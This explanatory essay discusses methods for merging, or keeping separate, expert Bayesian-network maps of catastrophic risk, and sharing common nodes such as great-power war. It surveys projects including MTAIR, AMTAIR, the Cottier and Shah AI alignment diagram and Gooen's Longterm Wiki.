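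The agency could also vote on the links one at a time and reject any that would complete a cycle. But then whoever sets the order of the votes can defeat a link by leaving it until last. Alternatively, the agency could choose the map without cycles that has the fewest disagreements with the experts' maps, which is close to what Torrijos and colleagues do. Several maps may tie, so the agency would need a rule for breaking ties.

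Voting link by link can delete an effect that every expert believes in. Suppose ten experts all think that nuclear war would cause famine, but each names a different intermediate step, such as smoke that blocks sunlight, a shortage of fertiliser or a collapse in shipping. No link gets more than one vote, so the combined map has no route from war to famine. Bradley and colleagues describe this problem in general terms but don't offer a solution. An analyst could avoid it by first asking the experts about the overall effect and then having them vote on the steps.

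### Reconciling the numbers

Once the teams have agreed on the links, averaging their probabilities looks like the easy part. But averages can create a dependence that nobody believes in. Suppose two experts agree that two safeguards fail independently, but disagree about how often:

| | First safeguard fails | Second safeguard fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
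| Pessimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

If the safeguards were independent in the averaged beliefs, the probability of both failing would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The experts' average probability of both failing is 0.41, so the merged map needs a link between the two safeguards, even though both experts consider them unrelated.

Whether 0.41 is a mistake depends on what the average means. If the analyst thinks one of the experts is right but doesn't know which, 0.41 is the correct probability. The failure of one safeguard would then be evidence that the pessimist is right, which is a reason to expect the other to fail. The analyst can represent this by adding a node for which expert is right and making it a parent of both safeguards. If the analyst instead thinks the truth lies midway between the experts, 0.25 is correct. In either case, repairing one safeguard would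 not make the other more reliable.

Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, which first appeared in 1999, prove that the problem isn't peculiar to averages. They show that no rule for combining the experts' joint probabilities can meet these four conditions:

- If all the experts think that two of the events are independent, the combined probabilities agree.
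- How likely one combination of events is relative to another depends only on the experts' probabilities for those two combinations.
- If all the experts have identical beliefs, the result is the same as those beliefs.
- No expert's beliefs always become the result.

So even if every expert draws the same map, the combined beliefs may not fit it.

A geometric mean works better than an ordinary one in some cases. The analyst multiplies the n experts' probabilities for each combination of events, takes the nth root, and rescales the results to add up to one. In the safeguards example, all four combinations get a probability of 0.25, so the safeguards stay independent. For a single yes-or-no event, this method is equivalent to the geometric mean of odds that Froolow used in the essay on AI risk.

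When experts agree that two events are independent, the geometric mean preserves that independence if there are only two events, but generally not if both cause a third. For example, if experts agree that an asteroid strike and a nuclear war are independent and that either could ruin the world's harvests, taking the geometric mean of their beliefs will generally make the strike and the war dependent. Pennock and Wellman show that the geometric mean does preserve the structure of Markov networks, which have links without arrows. An analyst can therefore convert each map to a Markov network by linking any two parents of the same node and dropping the arrows, then merge the networks and put arrows back, though this can add many links. The geometric mean also makes the combined probability of extinction zero if any one expert gives it a probability of zero, whatever the others think.

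Many analysts would instead merge the maps one probability table at a time, averaging the experts' numbers in each row. This keeps whatever structure the experts agreed on, and in the safeguards example it gives 0.25. But the result can depend on which way the arrows point. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, averaging two experts' tables gives a 30% chance that two events both happen when the arrow runs from the first event to the second, and 33.3% when the arrow is reversed, even though neither expert's beliefs have changed. They prove that every table-by-table rule has this defect unless it sometimes departs from the experts' view even when they all agree, or always follows one expert.

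The result also depends on whether people average their probabilities before or after updating on evidence. Matzkevich and Abramson describe two people who agree that A influences B but disagree about the probabilities. Suppose A is a government's plan to attack and B is the evacuation of its cities. Before any evacuation, one analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that the plan exists, and the other thinks there is a 10% chance. When the cities empty, they update to 97% and 14%, which average to about 56%. If they had averaged their probability tables first and then updated the merged map, they would have got 66%. Both calculations are correct, so people who intend to keep updating a merged map should decide in advance whether to average before or after each update.

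Bradley and colleagues defend working table by table, provided the experts first agree on the causal links. Their method deliberately lets the result depend on the arrows, because the arrows now represent agreed causal claims, which nobody is free to reverse. It preserves any independence that follows from causal claims the experts all share. It also lets the analyst weight the experts differently at each node. For example, the aid agency could rely mostly on a climatologist for the probability of drought and on a political scientist for the probability of conflict.

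Experts who were outvoted on a link can interpret a question about it in different ways. Suppose the merged map has an arrow from tension to war, and the analyst asks the second team how likely war is if tension is high. Its members might answer 33%, because high tension is evidence of war, or 10%, because they don't think raising tension would cause war. They could also answer as if they accepted the arrow, though Bradley and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone would work out that number. The analyst has to tell experts which interpretation to use, or the average will combine answers to different questions.

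### Keeping the maps separate

The alternative to merging is to keep several models, as participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk expected the field to do. One of two reasons Jackson and colleagues give is that different decisions need different models. A regulator checking whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold needs a model that is clear near the threshold, while someone choosing between safeguards needs one that represents how each safeguard works. A single model built for both purposes may distort the answers to both.

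The other reason is that disagreement between models is useful information. If models with different assumptions give similar results, that is some reason to trust them. If the results differ, the analyst can look for the assumption responsible. Merging the maps makes this comparison harder.

The two teams with different views of tension and war show how much a merger can hide. Suppose the first team gives high tension a 20% chance. It gives war a 30% chance if tension is high and 5% otherwise, and collapse a 40% chance after a war and 1% otherwise. The second team keeps its earlier numbers, and gives collapse a 15% chance if tension is high and 1% otherwise. The probability of collapse under each policy is then as follows:

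| Policy | First team | Second team | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Prevent the war | 1.0% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| End the tension | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Although the teams agree almost exactly about the danger, they disagree completely about what to do. Keeping both maps makes this visible, and also shows that ending the tension is slightly better on average. A merged map with a single arrow between tension and war can't represent both teams' views of what either policy would achieve.

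Averaging outputs has problems besides the lack of a track record for setting the weights. Jackson and colleagues say that how to combine outputs systematically, and how to explain the uncertainty when they diverge, are still open questions. Averaging can also double count evidence that several maps share. If two maps give 10% and a third gives 1%, the average is 7%. But if the first two took their main number from the same paper, they are closer to one opinion than two, and counting them once, for an average of 5.5%, would be fairer.

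Averaging the totals also makes sense only if the maps include the same causes. Suppose one team maps natural pandemics and estimates an 8% chance of one, and another maps laboratory accidents and estimates a 4% chance that one starts a pandemic. The average is 6%, which is lower than the risk from natural pandemics alone. These maps should be joined with an OR gate, which gives 11.7% if the two causes are independent. Real maps often overlap only partly, so an analyst may need to merge the parts that add new routes and keep separate versions of the parts where the teams disagree about how the world works.

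## How have shared maps been used to avoid duplicated research?

By the time teams have to merge their maps, each has already drawn and estimated some of the same things. Sharing the common parts from the start would save some of that work.

Duplicated research is easy to miss because it usually happens in the lower layers of a map. Funders would notice two identical studies of nuclear famine. But researchers who study nuclear famine, engineered pandemics and AI all need the probability of a great-power war, which would probably make each of these dangers worse. Each might spend months estimating it, then publish the estimate deep in a report on their own subject, where the others never find it.

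### One node, two targets

Suppose one team is estimating the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by the end of 2050, and another is estimating the probability of a catastrophe from an engineered pandemic. Both teams' maps have a node for great-power war.

| | Nuclear catastrophe | Pandemic catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if there is a great-power war | 10% | 5% |
| Probability if there is not | 0.5% | 1% |
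| Team's own estimate of war | 20% | 10% |
| Total using that estimate | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Total using a shared estimate of 15% | 1.9% | 1.6% |

The nuclear risk looks about 70% larger than the pandemic risk when each team uses its own estimate, but only 20% larger when both use the shared one. A funder who compared the original totals would have reacted mostly to a disagreement about war, which neither team set out to study.

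Sharing also saves time. If a proper study of war takes six months, n teams that share one study save 6 × (n − 1) months of work, minus the time they spend agreeing on it and keeping it up to date. Two teams save at most six months, and a long argument about definitions could use up much of that, while ten teams could save up to 54 months.

Some studies will happen only if teams share them. If a study of war costs $400,000 and is worth $300,000 to each of two teams, neither will pay for it alone, but if they split the cost, they gain a combined $200,000.

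With a joint map, researchers can also estimate quantities that they couldn't get from separate maps, such as the probability that both catastrophes happen. Because war raises both risks, that probability is about 0.08%, assuming nothing else connects them. Multiplying the two totals would give 0.03%.

### What the teams have to agree on first

As with merged maps, the teams need to use the same definition of great-power war. A few days of fighting on a disputed border might count for the nuclear team but not for the pandemic team, which cares about war because it could lead governments to restart their biological weapons programmes.

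They also need to use the same period, or have good reason to assume a constant hazard when they convert an estimate from one period to another. On that assumption, a 30% chance of war from 2027 to the end of 2100 becomes about 11% from 2027 to the end of 2050.

Conditioning assumptions are easier to overlook. Suppose there is a 25% chance that one country makes a breakthrough in military AI, and that the chance of war is 30% if this happens and 10% if it doesn't. The overall probability of war is then 15%. But a team whose map assumes the breakthrough has happened needs the 30% figure, and if it borrows the published 15%, it will underestimate the risk of war by half. So it is better to share a node's whole probability table than only its overall probability.

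Estimates change, so each map should record which version it uses. If the war researchers raise their figure to 25% after a crisis and only the nuclear team notices, its total is no longer comparable with the other team's. Each shared node also needs an owner who watches for relevant news, decides which corrections to accept, and tells the teams that use it. Without an owner, teams tend to keep copying the estimate after it is out of date.

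### A shared list of questions

The simplest thing to share is a list of what people need to know. In July 2020, Michael Aird published *Crucial questions for longtermists* for Convergence Analysis. Longtermists give high priority to improving the long-term future, and Aird complained that research relevant to them was scattered across articles, podcasts and blogs, and that people often used different terms for similar things. The post sorts the open questions into topics and splits each into smaller ones. For example, the question of how likely an economy is to recover from collapse leads to how many people it takes to support specialised work.

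Some of these topics serve as shared nodes, though they aren't called that. War has its own heading, separate from nuclear weapons, so someone who works on pandemics can find it. The questions about recovery matter equally to people who study nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

But the post is an outline, so it can't show one factor feeding into several others and has to repeat the factor instead. For example, the question of whether efforts to reduce a risk might backfire appears separately under AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology. The post also gives no probabilities, so a team could learn from it that others needed to know the chance of war, but couldn't get an estimate from it.

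Publishing the list did bring in outside knowledge. One question on the list was how small a population can be and still have enough genetic diversity to survive. A reader with a background in population biology replied that genetics was probably not the most important factor if, for example, 10,000 survivors were scattered across the world in 100 groups. That reply would have been useful to anyone about to spend months researching the genetics.

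Aird linked the questions to documents of notes and sources, planned to keep adding to them, and published a follow-up on when it is best to give money or do the work. In the original post, Aird left three larger tasks for the future: a visual map of how the questions relate, a systematic collection of people's beliefs, and formal models that readers could fill in with their own numbers.

### The Cottier and Shah diagram

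In a small example of successful sharing, Aird's post refers readers with questions about AI alignment to an existing diagram instead of repeating the work. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published the diagram in August 2019 in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*. Its boxes contain disputed hypotheses, such as whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly or whether present machine-learning methods can reach human level. Arrows lead from these to the scenarios and research approaches they support. For instance, if AI improves gradually, there is more reason to rely on correcting mistakes along the way.

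More than 30 later posts and comments link to the diagram. People evidently found it useful, though the links don't show that anyone avoided repeating work.

Cottier and Shah designed the diagram to help people discuss disagreements, which limits its other uses. They left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as the assumption that people will use AI in settings where a failure could be catastrophic. They also left out some arrows to keep the drawing readable. A reader who asked about one of these was told that the connection wasn't strong enough to fit the "clutter budget". Since a missing arrow in a Bayesian network is a claim of independence, someone who simply added probabilities to the boxes would be making claims that Cottier and Shah never intended.

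Readers also pointed out that the diagram covers AI that goes wrong by accident, but not people who misuse it or the chance that it makes nuclear war more likely. It has no box for how soon advanced AI will arrive, or for whether developers will be careful without outside pressure. Cottier agreed that the last omission was a crux.

In October 2021, a reader who had started to rebuild the diagram as a belief network, so that numbers could be added, found several arrows missing. The reader then asked whether anyone still used the diagram and whether there was a newer version. A newer version had begun to appear two months earlier. A link to it on the old diagram might have saved the reader some work.

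### MTAIR

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project produced the successor. It set out to extend the Cottier and Shah diagram and turn it into a quantitative model. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the project's first year, and members from outside the laboratory worked as volunteers.

MTAIR divided the subject into modules, each with its own nodes and links. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the project's summary report, describes modules on:

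- analogies and prior beliefs about intelligence,
- possible routes to high-level machine intelligence,
- how quickly capabilities would then grow,
- whether trained systems would develop goals of their own,
- what different kinds of safety research could achieve, and
- how things could go wrong.

Different people built different modules, and one team member led the work of joining them. The team used Analytica, a commercial program for decision models that lets users make linked copies of a node, called aliases. The team could therefore describe a factor such as progress in computer hardware once and include it in several modules.

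This solved the problem of shared nodes inside the project, but outsiders had more trouble reusing the model. They could view it in the free version of Analytica, but that version allowed editing only of small models, and a full licence was expensive. A team that wanted to adapt one module needed either the full licence or help from MTAIR's members.

For the second phase, the team planned to collect probabilities from experts and calculate the results by Monte Carlo simulation. *Elicitation for modeling transformative AI risks*, a post from the project, explains that a forecast of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is of little use if experts mean different things by the term or reject the concept. Before asking for probabilities, the team therefore used pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology. An expert receives cards with terms from the field, groups them, adds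 any that are missing, and explains the choices aloud. Different groupings can show that experts understand the terms differently.

When the team wrote the post, they had tried the method on one another but not on outside experts, and they could present the results only in long qualitative discussions. They also mentioned talking to other groups, many of which were doing related work. So several groups were collecting expert opinion at the same time, even though many projects could have shared that work.

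MTAIR's quantitative phase remained unfinished. The summary report describes an initial software version that could accept probabilities, and the project's 2023 model of AI risk quantified Carlsmith's six steps rather than the whole map. MTAIR gave other researchers a detailed structure and a common vocabulary, but it would have saved them more work if it had also provided maintained estimates they could borrow.

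### Extracting maps from papers

A team spent several years building MTAIR by hand, and much of the relevant reasoning already existed in published papers. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, describes AMTAIR, software that uses a language model to turn such papers into Bayesian networks.

The software has a five-stage pipeline, in which extraction takes two steps. First, the language model reads a paper and lists its claims in ArgDown, a notation for arguments, with the factors that bear on each claim underneath it. Then the software generates a question for each probability the network needs, and the language model looks for the answers. The result is in BayesDown, which adds probabilities to ArgDown, and a program then draws it as an interactive network.

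Meyer illustrates the notation with a textbook example in which rain and a sprinkler can each wet the grass, and rain also affects whether the sprinkler is on. Rain appears twice in the written version, under wet grass and under the sprinkler, but the network has a single node for it because both entries have the same label. Papers by different people will often use different labels, so someone still has to match their nodes by hand.

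Meyer argues in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, an early chapter of the thesis, that people can build and check a Bayesian network one piece at a time. Experts can then contribute what they know without understanding the rest of the network, which is also the main appeal of shared nodes.

Accuracy is hard to define for such a tool because two careful readers may draw different networks from the same paper, especially if its argument is informal. Meyer compared the software's networks with ones extracted by hand, but treats some differences between extractions as legitimate. A score against one reader's network therefore partly measures how closely the software matches that reader's interpretation.

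Numbers can change as people pass them on, even when the source is explicit. Carlsmith's report should be one of the easiest texts to extract because its steps and probabilities are stated openly, and Meyer uses it as the main test case. The chapter's summary, citing MTAIR's version of the argument, lists six premises with probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. These multiply to 6.4%, but the chapter gives the total as about 5%, Carlsmith's original result. Only the third and fourth figures match Carlsmith's. The first premise has also changed, from what becomes feasible by 2070 to what people develop this century. A shared node should therefore link to the original passage so that users can check the definition, date and number.

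AMTAIR is a prototype with a public notebook that others can run. It could make old arguments easier to reuse, but extracting a poor estimate accurately does not improve it.

### Gooen's diagram and the Longterm Wiki

Ozzie Gooen, founder of QURI, a small organisation that made software for working with uncertain numbers, later drew a much simpler map of AI's effects. It leads from "root factors" through "ultimate scenarios" to "ultimate outcomes". Gooen found many of the field's common concepts disorganised and hoped people would eventually settle on one or a few good arrangements of them.

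The diagram renames "accident risk" to "AI takeover" and "misuse risk" to "human-caused catastrophe". It also splits "systemic risk" into several parts, the main one being long-term lock-in, in which a bad state of affairs becomes permanent. The new names are clearer, but they don't always cover the same events as the old ones. If an obedient AI starts a war by mistake, that is an accident but not a takeover, so a team can't reuse its old estimate of accident risk for the "AI takeover" node without adjusting it.

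Gooen described the diagram as an early draft with some inelegant parts, and said the lines between the nodes, most of them generated by Anthropic's language model Claude, needed more work. Gooen also thought the diagram catered heavily to the preferences and biases of longtermists, especially those in AI safety, and had considered ending it with different nodes, such as the risk of catastrophe before AI transforms the world and the expected value of the future afterwards.

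A map that many groups can share has to leave out much of what each of them cares about. One reader objected that the diagram treated governance as only a subcomponent, although governance could control everything else. Gooen replied that the diagram was meant to be broad and elegant, not to show which factors mattered most. The same reader wanted a layer for philosophical assumptions, but Gooen worried that this would quickly become overwhelming.

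The diagram became part of the Longterm Wiki, which Gooen had language models write in full. Its page, *AI Transition Model*, has a clickable graph and a sortable table that rates the factors by qualities such as how uncertain they are. The whole site has about 550 pages, according to Longterm Wiki's *About This Wiki*. Each entry has a permanent identifier, so links to it still work if its page moves.

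Gooen put the cost of a basic page at $3 to $6, so 550 pages would cost $1,650 to $3,300, less than many researchers earn in a month. But Gooen warned that any percentage or grade without a citation might well be Claude's guess. The wiki could give teams a cheap first list of factors, but they would need to check its estimates before using them. Otherwise, three teams could copy the same guess into their reports, and a reader might mistake it for a consensus.

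In 2026, Gooen took a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind and announced that QURI was going into maintenance mode after about seven years, with no full-time staff and no new research. QURI had enough money to keep its main tools, Guesstimate and Squiggle, running for at least four years, and it would close two older forecasting sites. The announcement doesn't mention the wiki, which Gooen had earlier described as something between an official project and a personal one, so anyone who built on its pages would be relying on nodes without a clear owner.

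Funding was part of the difficulty. Gooen said that raising money had never been easy, and that two funds interested in this kind of work had closed fairly quickly. Upkeep is hard to pay for because the benefits go to many teams, and each would prefer that another paid.

### Reusable parts

Teams may find it easier to share part of a map than a whole one. Jackson and colleagues discuss shared parts such as lists of attack steps, recurring risk factors and common subgraphs (sections of a network with the nodes and links already in place). They expect these parts to reduce duplicated effort.

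A subgraph for breaking into a computer network, for example, could be used in both a model of ransomware and a model of spies stealing an AI system. Suppose it puts the chance of getting in at 20% for skilled attackers and 5% for unskilled ones. If one ransomware group in ten is skilled, the average chance in the ransomware model is 6.5%. The spies are all skilled, so the chance in their model is 20%. The teams building the two models can share the subgraph even though neither could use the other's overall probability of a break-in.

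Jackson and colleagues suggest starting from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that names and describes attackers' methods but gives no probabilities. SaferAI's cybercrime models already take their attack steps from it, so a new team that also used it could compare its model with SaferAI's step by step.

It will be hard to produce an equivalent of ATT&CK for loss of control over AI or for biological weapons. ATT&CK draws on many real attacks, but there has been no catastrophic loss of control. A detailed public list of the steps in a biological attack might help somebody carry one out. Participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling supported sharing general findings widely while keeping sensitive details for trusted technical bodies. They also thought a model's structure was often more useful to share than its numbers, which may be more sensitive and less likely to apply elsewhere.

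Shared parts also need an owner. Some participants wanted an independent organisation to collect and pass on information about AI risks. They pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists partly because companies hesitated to report problems directly to their regulators. But participants worried that risk modelling was already short of resources and would struggle to keep up with new dangers.

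### When duplication is worth paying for

A shared map can spread one team's omissions to everyone who uses it. Suppose each team has a 30% chance of overlooking a particular route to catastrophe. If two teams draw their maps independently, the chance that both overlook it is 9%. If the second team starts from the first team's map, the chance could be close to 30%, because people rarely notice what is missing from a list, as the car fault tree experiment showed.

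Errors in a shared estimate are also harder to detect. If ten teams use the same figure for war and it is twice as high as it should be, all ten overestimate the part of the risk that comes through war. Comparing their maps won't reveal the mistake, because every map uses the same figure. If the teams had made separate estimates, the figures would vary and somebody would ask why.

Teams can also unintentionally leave out the same things if they ask the same language model for a first draft and then treat their maps as independent work.

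Still, these reasons don't justify having ten teams spend six months each on the same question. Two independent studies would take 12 months of work instead of 60, and a large difference between them would show that something needed checking. A second study is most worthwhile for the nodes that appear in the most maps, since a mistake there would affect the most estimates.

Other duplicated work takes so little time that every team can keep doing it. A team can spend an afternoon listing the factors it thinks matter, before it looks at anyone else's map, and then compare its list with that map. It makes more sense to share the parts that take longest and that others can check, such as collections of historical incidents, definitions and sources.

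Workshop participants saw some appeal in an organisation like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on models that separate teams have built and reports on them together. The teams still work independently, but policymakers have one place to look. Participants also noted that governments with an interest in low estimates have put pressure on the panel, and that AI companies would have similar reasons to press for low estimates of AI risk.

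None of these projects reports how much duplicated research it prevented. Links, page counts and node counts show that people made or read a map, but not that anyone dropped a study because the answer was already there. A funder could test this by giving a shared map to a random half of the teams it supports, then comparing how long the two halves spend on common factors and how many important factors they miss. The second comparison matters as much as the first because a shared map could save time while leading every team to overlook the same danger.
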